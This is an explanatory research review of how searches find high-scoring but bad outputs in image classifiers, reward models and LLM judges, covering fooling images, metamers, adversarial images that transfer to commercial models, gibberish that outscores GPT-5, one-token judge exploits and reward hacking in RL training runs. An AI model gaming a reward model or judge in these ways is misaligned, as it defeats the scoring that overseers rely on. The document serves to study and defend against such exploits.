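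| Both give that label with at least 99% confidence | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Original network is more confident, among images with the same label | 96.6% | 92.2% |

If the second network's labels were unrelated to the first's, the two networks would agree on about 0.1% of ImageNet images and 10% of digit images. The images must therefore contain features that both networks learned. Far fewer ImageNet images kept a confidence of 99%, partly because of how the researchers measured it. The median confidence in the main experiment was 88.11%, so more than half of the ImageNet images probably fell short of 99% even on the network they were evolved for.

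Transfer was weaker between different network designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. The faint patterns found by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed between 39% and 74% of answers on networks other than the one they came from.

A digit can have more than one solution even when repeated runs agree. The direct encoding reached the same 99.99% confidence on LeNet with irregular static that had no clear bars. The bars may recur both because they are a feature of handwritten 1s and 2s and because the pattern-generating encoding starts with simple shapes. Runs that use the same encoding share its biases, so repeating them can make the high-scoring set look more uniform than it is.

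### What the encoding and starting point decide

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) found that the direct encoding's median was only 21.59% because the search had stopped too early. The low median is therefore not evidence that AlexNet has few high-scoring images made of static. A repeat of the experiment with the original budget of about 8,000 scored images per category reached a similar median of 25.89%. With 50,000 per category and a larger population, the median rose to 99.91%.

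They also ran both encodings on two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 (a transformer for images). They tried a simpler search too, which starts from a black image and changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, keeping the change only if the confidence rises. It produces scattered dots on black, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. The table shows median confidence across the 1,000 categories, with about 50,000 scored images per category for each method.

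| Network | Pattern-generating encoding | Direct encoding | Scattered dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

For most categories, the same network gives high confidence to regular patterns, dense static and nearly empty images. These look like three different kinds of image to a person, but the same feature could be responsible for the high confidence in all three. For example, a few well-placed dots might activate the same internal detector as a full pattern.

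The starting image affected how quickly the one-pixel search succeeded. Gupta and colleagues got the highest confidence from a black start and the lowest from random pixels, while a white start made slightly slower progress than a black one. In gradient ascent, the starting image can also change the final image. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to their starting image that was too faint to notice, at about one brightness level out of 255, but different draws of this noise led to different images for the same category. They describe these images as different local optima, meaning that no small change to any of them would raise its score further.

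How the image is encoded can also determine whether the result is an exploit or a good output. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimised images to match written descriptions, as scored by CLIP. When they adjusted pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. When they instead represented the image as a sum of layers at increasing resolutions, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together, they got recognisable pictures, such as a volcano erupting in an Icelandic landscape.

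The layers change the path that gradient ascent takes but don't exclude any images, because the full-resolution layer can produce every image by itself. A value in a coarse layer controls many pixels, so its gradient adds up the gradients of all those pixels. These largely cancel if raising the score requires brightening some pixels and darkening others, but if it requires brightening a whole region, they reinforce each other and the coarse layer changes quickly. Broad shapes therefore form faster than they would if each pixel were adjusted separately.

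In the search that produced the volcano rather than noise, Fort and Whitaker used the layers, but they also averaged the scores of three CLIP models and applied random shifts and noise to the image. When they tested these additions without the layers, the image had some structure but was not coherent. They say a single CLIP model is enough, although some CLIP models worked badly for reasons they could not identify.

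Fort and Whitaker ran the volcano search four times and got four different scenes, which varied in lighting, perspective and detail. All four reasonably match the description, so the searches found several high-scoring images without exploiting CLIP. Someone who searched only with the layered encoding could therefore wrongly conclude that CLIP's high-scoring images are mostly good, while someone who adjusted pixels directly could conclude that they are mostly noise.

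### Matching a whole pattern of activations

A search that targets a single score constrains only one number. A stricter search could require an image to reproduce all of a network's activations at some stage for a particular photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this search in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They borrowed the word "metamer" from research on human vision, where it means a stimulus that is physically different from another but looks identical. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same internal activations as a natural image or sound.

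The researchers recorded the activations A that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. Starting from noise, they used 24,000 steps of gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a new image, minimising the difference ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖ between its activations A′ and the photograph's. They accepted the image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if, on three measures, its activations matched the photograph's much better than those of random pairs of training images matched each other.

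Each later stage of these networks depends only on the stage before it, so an image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, including the final scores. If the threshold t is the photograph's score, the photograph's metamers are all in the high-scoring set or, because the match is approximate, very close to it.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the metamers, using 400 photographs in 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. People identified about 89% of natural photographs in a laboratory pilot, and the online participants did at least as well. Metamers from early stages were usually easy to recognise and resembled the original photograph. For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, recognition fell from stage to stage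 and was near chance at the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise.

Matching a whole late-stage activation pattern is a much stricter target than one score, but it still allows both the photograph and images that people cannot recognise. Counting dimensions helps explain why. The early stages of an image network can output more numbers than the image contains, so matching all of them leaves little freedom to change the image. The final stage of an ImageNet classifier outputs only 1,000 scores. Matching them would normally use up about 1,000 of an image's 150,528 dimensions, leaving more than 149,000 in which the image can vary. CLIP compresses an image of the same size to 512 numbers, so matching its output leaves slightly more dimensions free.

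The metamers were also mostly specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and across networks and stages, the metamers they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people too. By contrast, 64.4% of evolved images kept their label on a second AlexNet. The encoding may explain part of the difference, because regular patterns more easily contain features that many networks share, while pixel-by-pixel optimisation can use quirks of one network. However, Nguyen and colleagues compared two networks with identical designs, whereas the metamer tests compared networks that differed in design or training.

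The results in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) fit this explanation. Metamers generated from the late stages of a single network were again unrecognisable, but images optimised to match several networks at once could look natural.

Feather and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to label deliberately altered images correctly. Their metamers were easier to recognise than those of standard networks, though still harder than photographs. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Changing the search instead, by adding a preference for smooth images, made a standard AlexNet's metamers somewhat more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did.

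Feather and colleagues do not count how many unrelated metamers a photograph has, and they warn that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found different ones by searching without gradients for images that a network treats as equivalent to a reference photograph. At every depth tested, these images were much farther from the photograph than gradient-based metamers were. In standard networks, those from late stages were also much easier for other networks to recognise. Gradient descent from noise therefore tends to reach noise-like metamers, but a network's metamers also include recognisable images.

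### Tests on newer models

Tests by Gupta and colleagues confirm that unrecognisable images still get high confidence from a ResNet and a vision transformer. The transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool with the direct encoding. But these are not the newest vision models. The researchers also did not measure how similar the images from their five runs were, so the original claim that each category has many different solutions has not been retested as directly. The variety of image types that succeed does make that claim more plausible.

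High-scoring sets for different targets can also overlap. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images that CLIP scores highly for many very different descriptions, although people find the images unrecognisable or unrelated to the descriptions. Three search methods could find such images, including one that used only the model's outputs. An image optimised for a few captions also scored highly for many related ones. Searches for ten different descriptions could therefore all end at the same image, so the number of targets an optimiser can satisfy is a poor guide to the number of distinct solutions.

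Adversarial images still transfer to much larger systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to mislead public CLIP models, and the same images misled commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or hide explicit content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on which of six models was tested. Because these were subtle changes to real photographs, the result shows that current models share weaknesses with older ones, but it doesn't show how many separate weaknesses they have.

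Recent evidence on image reward models shows more agreement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines generators trained against several kinds of reward, some for attractiveness and others for how well an image matches its prompt. Under all these rewards, the generators tended to fail in the same way, by producing images with visible artefacts. However, "artefacts" is a broad label that could cover several exploit families. The generators also started from models that already made realistic pictures, so they may have reached only the exploits closest to what they could already produce.

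## What searches find in reward models for text

In the image experiments, changing how a program stored an image changed which high-scoring images it found. Zhang and colleagues made a similar change with text. Their attacking language model writes a response, and a fixed rule swaps its tokens for others before the reward model scores it, which turns ordinary sentences into gibberish. Training therefore starts with texts that a language model would almost never write directly, and the attacking model uses only the scores to learn which of them the reward model rates highly.

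They tried two rules, one that relies on a mismatch between the vocabularies of two models and one that shuffles a single vocabulary at random. The shuffle is one-to-one, so in principle the attacking model could still produce almost any text, including good answers. Like the layered encoding for images, the shuffle only changes which outputs are easy to reach.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

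The researchers trained each attacking model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They ran both searches against two frozen Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The table's last column gives the share of the 800 responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Fixed scorer | Source of responses | Average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
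|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama) | GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Skywork (Llama) | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Skywork (Llama) | Mismatch search | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Skywork (Llama) | Shuffle search | +43.78 | 100% |
| Skywork (Qwen) | GPT-5 | +8.12 | – |
| Skywork (Qwen) | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen) | Mismatch search | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen) | Shuffle search | +14.81 | 92.9% |

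The random sequences were 2,048 tokens long, the maximum for the searches too, so length alone does not earn a high score.

Against the Llama-based model, the worst of the shuffle search's eight responses to a prompt averaged +42.78 and the best averaged +44.54, so a few lucky outputs do not explain the averages. This narrow range does not show whether the eight responses were similar to each other, because the random sequences, which have almost nothing in common, had a similarly narrow range, from −4.16 to −2.33.

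On the Qwen-based reward model, 57 of the shuffle search's 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. GPT-5's answers to those prompts may have scored unusually well. One of its answers scored +18.50 on this reward model, higher than the search's average.

Both attacking models succeeded on prompts they had not seen in training. Each may have learned a single pattern and repeated it whatever the prompt, much as one image can get a high CLIP score for many descriptions. Zhang and colleagues do not report scoring each response against the other 99 prompts, which would have tested this.

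### A late jump in the score

The gibberish responses are repetitive, so the researchers tested whether a short piece of one would score as well as the whole. They cut the responses that the mismatch search found for the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's +17.48, but above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

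Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high score depends on the length of the sequence. But cutting a response also changes how it ends, and the ending may matter more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines the same reward model by reading its internal state at the last token, just before the layer that produces the score. Earlier text can affect the score only through that final state. Training also rewarded the attacking model for complete responses, so it did not favor responses that would still score well when shortened. Removing 256 tokens from the start or middle of a response, while keeping the ending, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the ending.

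The jump may also limit what readers can learn from the published examples, which leave out part of each response. A reader who compares the openings of two pieces of gibberish may be comparing text that contributes little to the score. The researchers did not repeat the length test on the shuffle search's responses. A high score after 300 tokens, for example, would have suggested that the two searches exploit the reward model in different ways.

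### Whether the two searches found different exploits

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method learns "distinct adversarial token patterns" across the two rules and the two reward models. That is plausible for the two rules, but the paper does not establish it, because it gives only a few example responses and reports no measure of similarity between responses within or between searches.

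For the Llama-based model, the mismatch example answers a question about life as a graduate student, and the shuffle example answers a request for a story about a girl and her dog, so some of the difference between them could come from the prompts. Both examples repeat a few strings and mix in fragments of several languages. A person might call them two styles of gibberish, but the reward model could be responding to the same property in both.

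The two searches against the Llama-based model also used different attackers, Qwen for the mismatch search and Llama for the shuffle search, so a difference in their results could come from the rule or from the attacker. We also can't tell how much the results would vary by chance, because the researchers drew one random shuffle for each vocabulary and report only one set of results for each combination of rule and reward model.

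The searches ended with gibberish that scored differently, at +33.64 and +43.78. They may have found different exploits, or the mismatch search may have made less progress with the same one.

A larger version of the same experiment could settle much of this. It would use perhaps ten shuffles, with several attackers per shuffle that differ only in their random seed, all answering the same prompts. The researchers would compare complete responses within each run, between seeds and between shuffles. They would use random tokens to measure how similar unrelated texts are, and several good answers to each prompt to measure how much good outputs vary. Testing both attacking models with both kinds of rule would separate the effect of the attacker from that of the rule.

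Using many shuffles makes the test demanding, because each shuffle starts the search among different texts. To produce the same gibberish under ten shuffles, the attackers would have to write ten different underlying texts. Doing so would be strong evidence that one weakness dominates. If the gibberish varied between shuffles but not between seeds, the starting point would probably determine which of several solutions the search reaches. Variation between seeds under the same shuffle would be the clearest evidence of multiplicity, because those runs differ only by chance.

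Differently worded gibberish could still belong to one exploit family, so the comparison would also have to examine why each response scores well. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that studies of reward hacking report the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Deciding what counts as an exploit is easy with gibberish, because these responses are clearly not answers.

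### Readable exploits on the same scorer

Readable text, like gibberish, can fool a reward model. The main methods Zhang and colleagues list are excessive length, flattery, persuasive but wrong answers, and short phrases that sway language models acting as judges. Their list draws on separate studies, so it does not show that any single scorer can be fooled in all these ways.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five traits (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) on scorers that included four reward models trained on an earlier collection of Skywork preference data and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait. They then had it rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in each pair were the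 model's rewrites. Three people also judged each pair.

The reward models preferred answers with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs. People mostly liked the lists too, so a high score for a list is not much of an exploit. The models preferred padded answers less strongly, at 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

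The results for flattery were more mixed. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, although they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people did in about 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues average most of these figures across models, so the figures show that all five faults occur in a group of similar scorers, but not that each scorer has all five.

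Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including both Skywork models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, so their results are more closely linked to the gibberish results. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in either version. An older model picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the shorter incorrect answer. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

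Length therefore belongs on a general list of exploits, but padding might not work against a current reward model, and shortening the output might work better.

Fein and colleagues tested for persuasive errors by comparing answers stated directly with the same answers after an opening phrase of doubt. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When they added the hedge to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy in picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. These models, which gave high scores to gibberish, therefore also reward misplaced confidence. They showed further biases towards flattery, the writing styles of particular language models, and answers in certain positions.

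Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, report two more faults in a scorer they call Skywork-V2-8B, which is either one of the attacked models or a close relative. They used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine possible biases, and found that the reward model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing and responses with invented content. Invented content fits the category of persuasive errors, but redundant spacing does not.

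These comparisons are weaker evidence about the high-scoring set than the gibberish is. They show that a trait can raise a score or make a bad answer beat some alternative, but a bad answer that gains two points may still score far below a good one. The gibberish, by contrast, scored higher than GPT-5's answers. A bias indicates which traits an optimiser is likely to favour, but finding out how far the optimiser can raise the score requires a search.

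### Very short replies

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a readable exploit that emerged in a failed training run. A language model was being trained on reasoning problems, and a second language model, the judge, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The first model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, but the judge kept accepting them, even though they were mostly stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them.

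The researchers then tested ten very short replies on ten existing judges, using the same five sets of questions for each. The replies included a blank space, single punctuation marks, stock openings and one-word headings in several languages. None contained an answer, so the judges should have rejected them all. On the GSM8K maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed training run, accepted the replies 77.2% to 90.9% of the time, depending on the reply, while GPT-4o accepted them 0.3% to 53.6% of the time.

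The evidence clearly shows that many different replies can fool one fixed scorer, but they may work for the same reason. With Qwen2.5-72B, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the ten replies' average acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. Since one change stopped all ten from working, they probably exploit the same fault on those problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the same change reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

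Another judge, General-Verifier, was more selective. On all five sets of questions, it accepted a blank space and one stock opening more than 10% of the time, and it accepted none of the other eight replies that often. On the hardest maths problems, it accepted the blank space 50.5% of the time and that opening 87.0% of the time, but a different stock opening only 4.0% of the time. The two openings look more like each other than like a blank space, so appearance was a poor guide to which replies this judge would accept.

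These judges differ from the Skywork reward models, which give a numerical score without a reference answer, so Zhao and colleagues do not show that short replies work on the scorers that rewarded gibberish. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge when they tested the other readable exploits, length and flattery, but they instructed it to choose between two responses. A judge's score depends on its instructions as well as its weights, so GPT-4o was not quite the same fixed scorer in the two studies.

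### Several runs against one reward model

Few studies compare the exploits that independent searches find in one frozen reward model. The closest recent example was designed to prevent reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models against two reward models, one for clinical counselling replies and one for short stories. In one version of the training, a separate language model examined 32 responses every five steps for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then penalized later responses for each habit this language model had named. The method resembles a search that penalizes exploits as it finds them.

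In 200 steps, it named 20 habits in the counselling replies and 15 in the stories. The counselling habits included asking several questions at once, offering the patient a list of options, and announcing an insight the patient had not expressed. The story habits included garbled fragments, inflated length, and villains who change sides too easily.

The 20 counselling habits represent fewer than 20 exploit families. The researchers used a second check to remove duplicates, but five of the habits still describe some form of explanation that the patient did not request. The number also depends on the procedure, which could add at most one habit per round, and on how finely the examining model divides behaviour. No one tested whether each habit raised the score by itself. The examining model looked for habits in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, so some habits may merely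 have accompanied whatever the reward model rewarded.

Baldo and colleagues also trained models without any penalties, which shows the effect of an ordinary search on the same reward models. By the end of training, over 90% of the counselling replies had at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Scores on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39 on a six-point scale while the reward model's score kept rising. Language models scored that benchmark, but the decline appeared with three different judges.

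Different search runs could produce similar outputs even when a reward model has many separate faults, because every run can learn to exploit several of them in a single reply. For example, a reply to a patient can open with filler, restate what the patient said at length and end with a menu of options, collecting whatever reward the model gives for each habit. Gibberish and readable text are harder to combine, since mixing in gibberish makes the text unreadable.

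The story-writing run became even more uniform. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model probably overvalues other themes too. A run with a different random seed might have converged on castles or ghosts, but the paper does not report one.

Baldo and colleagues report a partly independent search against the same counselling reward model. In this search, the language model held a conversation with a simulated patient for up to four replies, instead of adding one reply to an existing transcript. Some of the named habits were the same in both searches, including asking multiple questions and offering menus of options. This suggests some exploits are easy for any similar search to find, but the two searches shared a starting model and an examining model, so some agreement was likely anyway. Baldo and colleagues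 do not count how many habits the two lists share.

Other studies examine one scorer with several tools or look for several faults, but do not repeat the search in this way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six possible exploits from 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) compares methods for finding a given reward model's mistakes, and its results show that the kind of mistake found depends partly on the method. Random changes to the text and prompts that asked for particular attributes could expose errors on the kind of response that people reject, but failed on the kind that people prefer. A search guided by the reward model did better on preferred responses.

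A single search can also miss an exploit that is known to exist. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a judge known biases and trained language models against it. In almost every run, the rewarded behaviour became at least 40% more common over the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was a bias towards a rigid format, on one dataset. The small model being trained could produce that format only 66% of the time, though it easily produced the wording, tone and self-praise that other biases rewarded. Someone who saw only that run could have concluded that the judge did not have this bias.

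## Whether different-looking solutions share one cause

Two exploits that look unrelated can depend on the same fault in the scorer, so a search may find more distinct exploits than there are faults. The outputs alone rarely show whether two exploits share a fault. Researchers have instead looked for paths between two inputs along which a network's confidence stays high, and have traced how a network processes different inputs internally.

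### Joining two photographs

Research on training found that a path through the space of possible weights usually joins two separately trained networks, and that the networks along this path also perform well. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) kept GoogLeNet's weights fixed and looked for similar paths through the space of images.

They measured *loss*, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the network's confidence in the intended class. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to 99.9% confidence and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%, so a lower loss means a higher score.

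In their main example, A and C are two photographs of jackfruit, each with a loss of about 0.0001 or less. The researchers blended them in 1,000 different proportions, which gives a straight line of images from A to C, and took the blend with the highest loss as B. They then used gradient descent on B's pixels to lower its loss. Each change had to be at right angles to the line between A and C, so that B could not move back towards either photograph, and penalties kept the changes small and smooth.

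After 1,024 steps, the corrected image, B′, looked almost identical to B. The largest change to any pixel was 1–5% of the largest pixel value. They then drew straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C, and the loss stayed below 0.001 along both.

They found a path between the images in every pair they tried, including some unlikely ones. In one pair of synthetic images, the first partly resembled a golf ball and the second was a fine-grained pattern with no visible object, but a single correction was enough to join them.

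The reason for a high score can change gradually along such a path while the score itself hardly changes. At A, the network presumably recognises a jackfruit. B′ is a blend of two photographs with a faint computed pattern added, and the network's confidence there depends partly on the pattern, since the blend alone did not reach the threshold. Vrabel and colleagues compare this correction to the way attackers make adversarial examples.

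### Photographs and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues also looked for a path between a photograph and an adversarial image. They altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet confidently labelled it a golf ball, then tried to connect it to a photograph of a real golf ball. After one correction, large barriers remained on both halves of the path. They had to repeat the correction on each half, so the final path had more bends than the one between two jackfruit.

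To see whether this was typical, they measured the loss along the uncorrected straight line for 5,000 pairs of photographs from the same class and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image. The highest loss on the line averaged 2.27 for the pairs of photographs and 5.82 for the pairs with an adversarial image.

Many photographs in this larger sample already had a substantial loss, so the researchers also calculated the gap between the highest loss on the line and the loss of the worse of the two images. The gap averaged 1.00 for pairs of photographs (median 0.47) and 5.19 for mixed pairs (median 5.30). In the median pair of photographs, GoogLeNet's confidence in the worst blend was about 63% of its confidence in the less certain photograph. In the median mixed pair, the corresponding figure was about 0.5%.

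This suggests that the network labels the adversarial image for a different reason, but the comparison is confounded. The photographs in a pair show the same kind of object, whereas the adversarial image still looks like a revolver. Blending it with a golf ball mixes two kinds of object, which could raise the loss even without an attack. Ordinary photographs that GoogLeNet confidently mislabels would have been a useful comparison, because they also show the wrong object but contain no computed pattern.

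The researchers used the difference to build a detector for adversarial images. It blends a suspect image with a reference photograph from the class the network assigned to the suspect image, and records the loss at points between the two images. It then passes the loss curve and the network's output scores to a second classifier. The researchers tested the detector on the two CIFAR datasets (CIFAR-100 has 100 categories) against five standard attacks, and compared it with five existing detectors. The table shows the percentage of images each detector classified correctly.

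| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier detector | CIFAR-10, best existing | CIFAR-100, barrier detector | CIFAR-100, best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

Vrabel and colleagues say that their detector does better on the more advanced attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. It does in three of the four comparisons, but an existing detector did better against DeepFool on CIFAR-100. They say its results on FGSM, BIM and PGD are weak because those attacks mainly push an image away from its correct class, while the other two also aim for a particular wrong class, which produces a clearer barrier.

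### Paths in an untrained network

A low-loss path between two images does not by itself show that they share a learned feature, because such paths can exist in an untrained network. Vrabel and colleagues found one in a ResNet-18 with random weights. They optimised pairs of noise images until the network assigned both images in a pair to the same class with a loss below 0.0005. After two rounds of corrections, they had a path of four straight segments between two of these images, with a loss below 0.001 throughout.

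They suggest that the connections arise because the space has so many dimensions, and support this with percolation theory. On a flat square grid where each cell is open with probability p, independently of the others, open cells join into one vast cluster once p exceeds about 0.59. In higher dimensions each cell has more neighbours, so this threshold is much lower, and it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

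To apply this to a network, the researchers divide the input space into cubes small enough that the output barely changes within one, and label each cube by its approximate output. Two inputs with similar outputs are connected if a chain of touching cubes with the same label joins them. With thousands of dimensions, almost all the cubes with a given label would belong to one cluster, even if each label were rare. The researchers conjecture that, in a randomly initialised network, the probability that two random inputs with similar outputs are connected approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

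This remains a conjecture. The sketched proof assumes that neighbouring cubes get their labels independently, but in neural networks the labels are correlated because similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Vrabel and colleagues expect this correlation to make connections more likely, but they haven't proved it. The argument also covers only untrained networks. For trained ones, they speculate that the paths are nearly straight because training favours functions that change little between similar inputs.

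Even if the conjecture is false, the path found in the untrained network cannot reflect any feature learned from data, so finding a path in a trained network is weak evidence that two exploits share a cause. A failed search is also weak evidence that their causes differ, since a better search might find a path. This work concerns images, and the method would need adapting for text because it requires inputs that can change continuously.

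### Blind spots

An image classifier can also stay confident in one class while the picture changes into something else. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved from a photograph of a goose towards one of a Scottish terrier while keeping a ResNet-50's confidence in "goose" almost constant.

At each step, their program computes the difference between the current image and the terrier, and the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's confidence changes fastest. It subtracts from the difference the part that lies along the gradient, then moves the image a short way along what remains. Because the confidence may still drift, the program adds a small correction to raise it again, and it stops if the confidence falls too far below that of the original photograph. The gradient takes up only one of the image's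 150,528 dimensions at each step, so the program usually has many other directions to move in.

The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still labels it a goose with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such images *blind spots*. They repeated the procedure with about 1,000 source photographs and five targets for each. With the standard ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets averaged 0.008, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

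The program's route from the goose to the terrier can bend, but images along the straight line from the goose to the blind spot also score highly. The network's average confidence in the source class along such lines was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the source photographs. The researchers describe this part of the high-scoring set as star-like, with the goose photograph at the centre and a straight arm towards each target. Scores are less consistent between the arms, and confidence averaged 0.56 across triangles formed by a source photograph and two of its blind spots.

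An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had blind spots. They were further from their targets (0.029), but the average confidence across the triangles was higher (0.83).

Outputs can be connected without sharing a cause. In an extreme case, the classifier's confidence stays high along the straight line between the goose photograph, a good output, and the false terrier, an exploit. A path like this can also join two exploits that have nothing else in common.

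Ordinary adversarial images gave a different result. When Balasubramanian and colleagues altered photographs with standard attacks and drew a straight line from each to a real photograph of the attack's target class, the median confidence along the line fell almost to zero before rising again. This agrees with the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured. Two altered images of a terrier, both labelled "goose", can therefore differ in whether confidence stays high along the straight line to the real goose. The barrier detector would probably miss a blind spot made from the detector's own reference photograph, since the line between the two has almost no barrier.

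### Eight hundred vectors at right angles

Language models let researchers look more closely at what happens after the input. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations at one layer to change its behaviour. The model's weights stay fixed, as a scorer's do, and researchers can search for several vectors that produce the same effect.

An informal experiment in 2024 did this with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model that represents each token as 2,048 numbers at each layer. An earlier search had found a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer questions in Python code. For the new experiment, the researcher recorded the layer-16 activations this vector produced, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, then used gradient descent to search for another layer-8 vector that would reproduce that average. After each step, the researcher's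 program removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original or any vector already found, so all the resulting vectors were at right angles to each other.

A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 such vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in languages such as JavaScript. From about the 1,030th onwards, most vectors made the model refuse the test prompt or answer it in ordinary prose.

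The new vectors worked on prompts that the search had not used. With about the first 700 vectors, the model's next-token probabilities were very close to those under the original vector, but with later vectors they were often very different. The new vectors were about 20 units long, and some stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to 7, the length of the original. The vectors that failed late in the sequence were also shorter, so their failure could be due to their length as much as their direction.

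Searches that started from vectors for three other behaviours also found large families. For two of these behaviours, comparing next-token probabilities did not show where the vectors stopped working, although a person reading the responses could tell. The comparison used only one token position in one prompt.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the researcher presented it as a puzzle with no settled explanation. The steering vectors are a clear example of solutions that have nearly the same effect despite being as different as possible by the usual measure, though they aren't exploits of a reward model.

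### How much one direction could explain

A reply to the experiment proposed that there is one true "coding" direction and that each vector contains a little of it. Vectors at right angles to each other can all lean slightly towards the same direction, and Bessel's inequality limits how far. If u₁, …, u_k are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and d is any direction of length 1, then

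(u₁·d)² + (u₂·d)² + … + (u_k·d)² ≤ 1.

If all k vectors have the same cosine similarity c with d, this becomes kc² ≤ 1, so c can be at most 1/√k, or about 0.035 for 800 vectors. A vector of length 20 with that cosine moves the activations about 0.7 units along d. The original vector, of length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to move them as far. Shortening one of the new vectors to length 7 would reduce the movement to about 0.25 units, which could explain why the shortened vectors failed.

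In the discussion that followed, another commenter put the limit for 800 vectors at a cosine of 0.05. That is too high, because a single direction can have a cosine of 0.05 with at most 400 vectors that are exactly at right angles to each other. The commenter's derivation adds up the similarities between all pairs of vectors but counts each pair once instead of twice, which doubles the number of vectors allowed. Correcting this also gives 1/√k. The mistake doesn't affect the main point, since a single direction could still account for 800 vectors.

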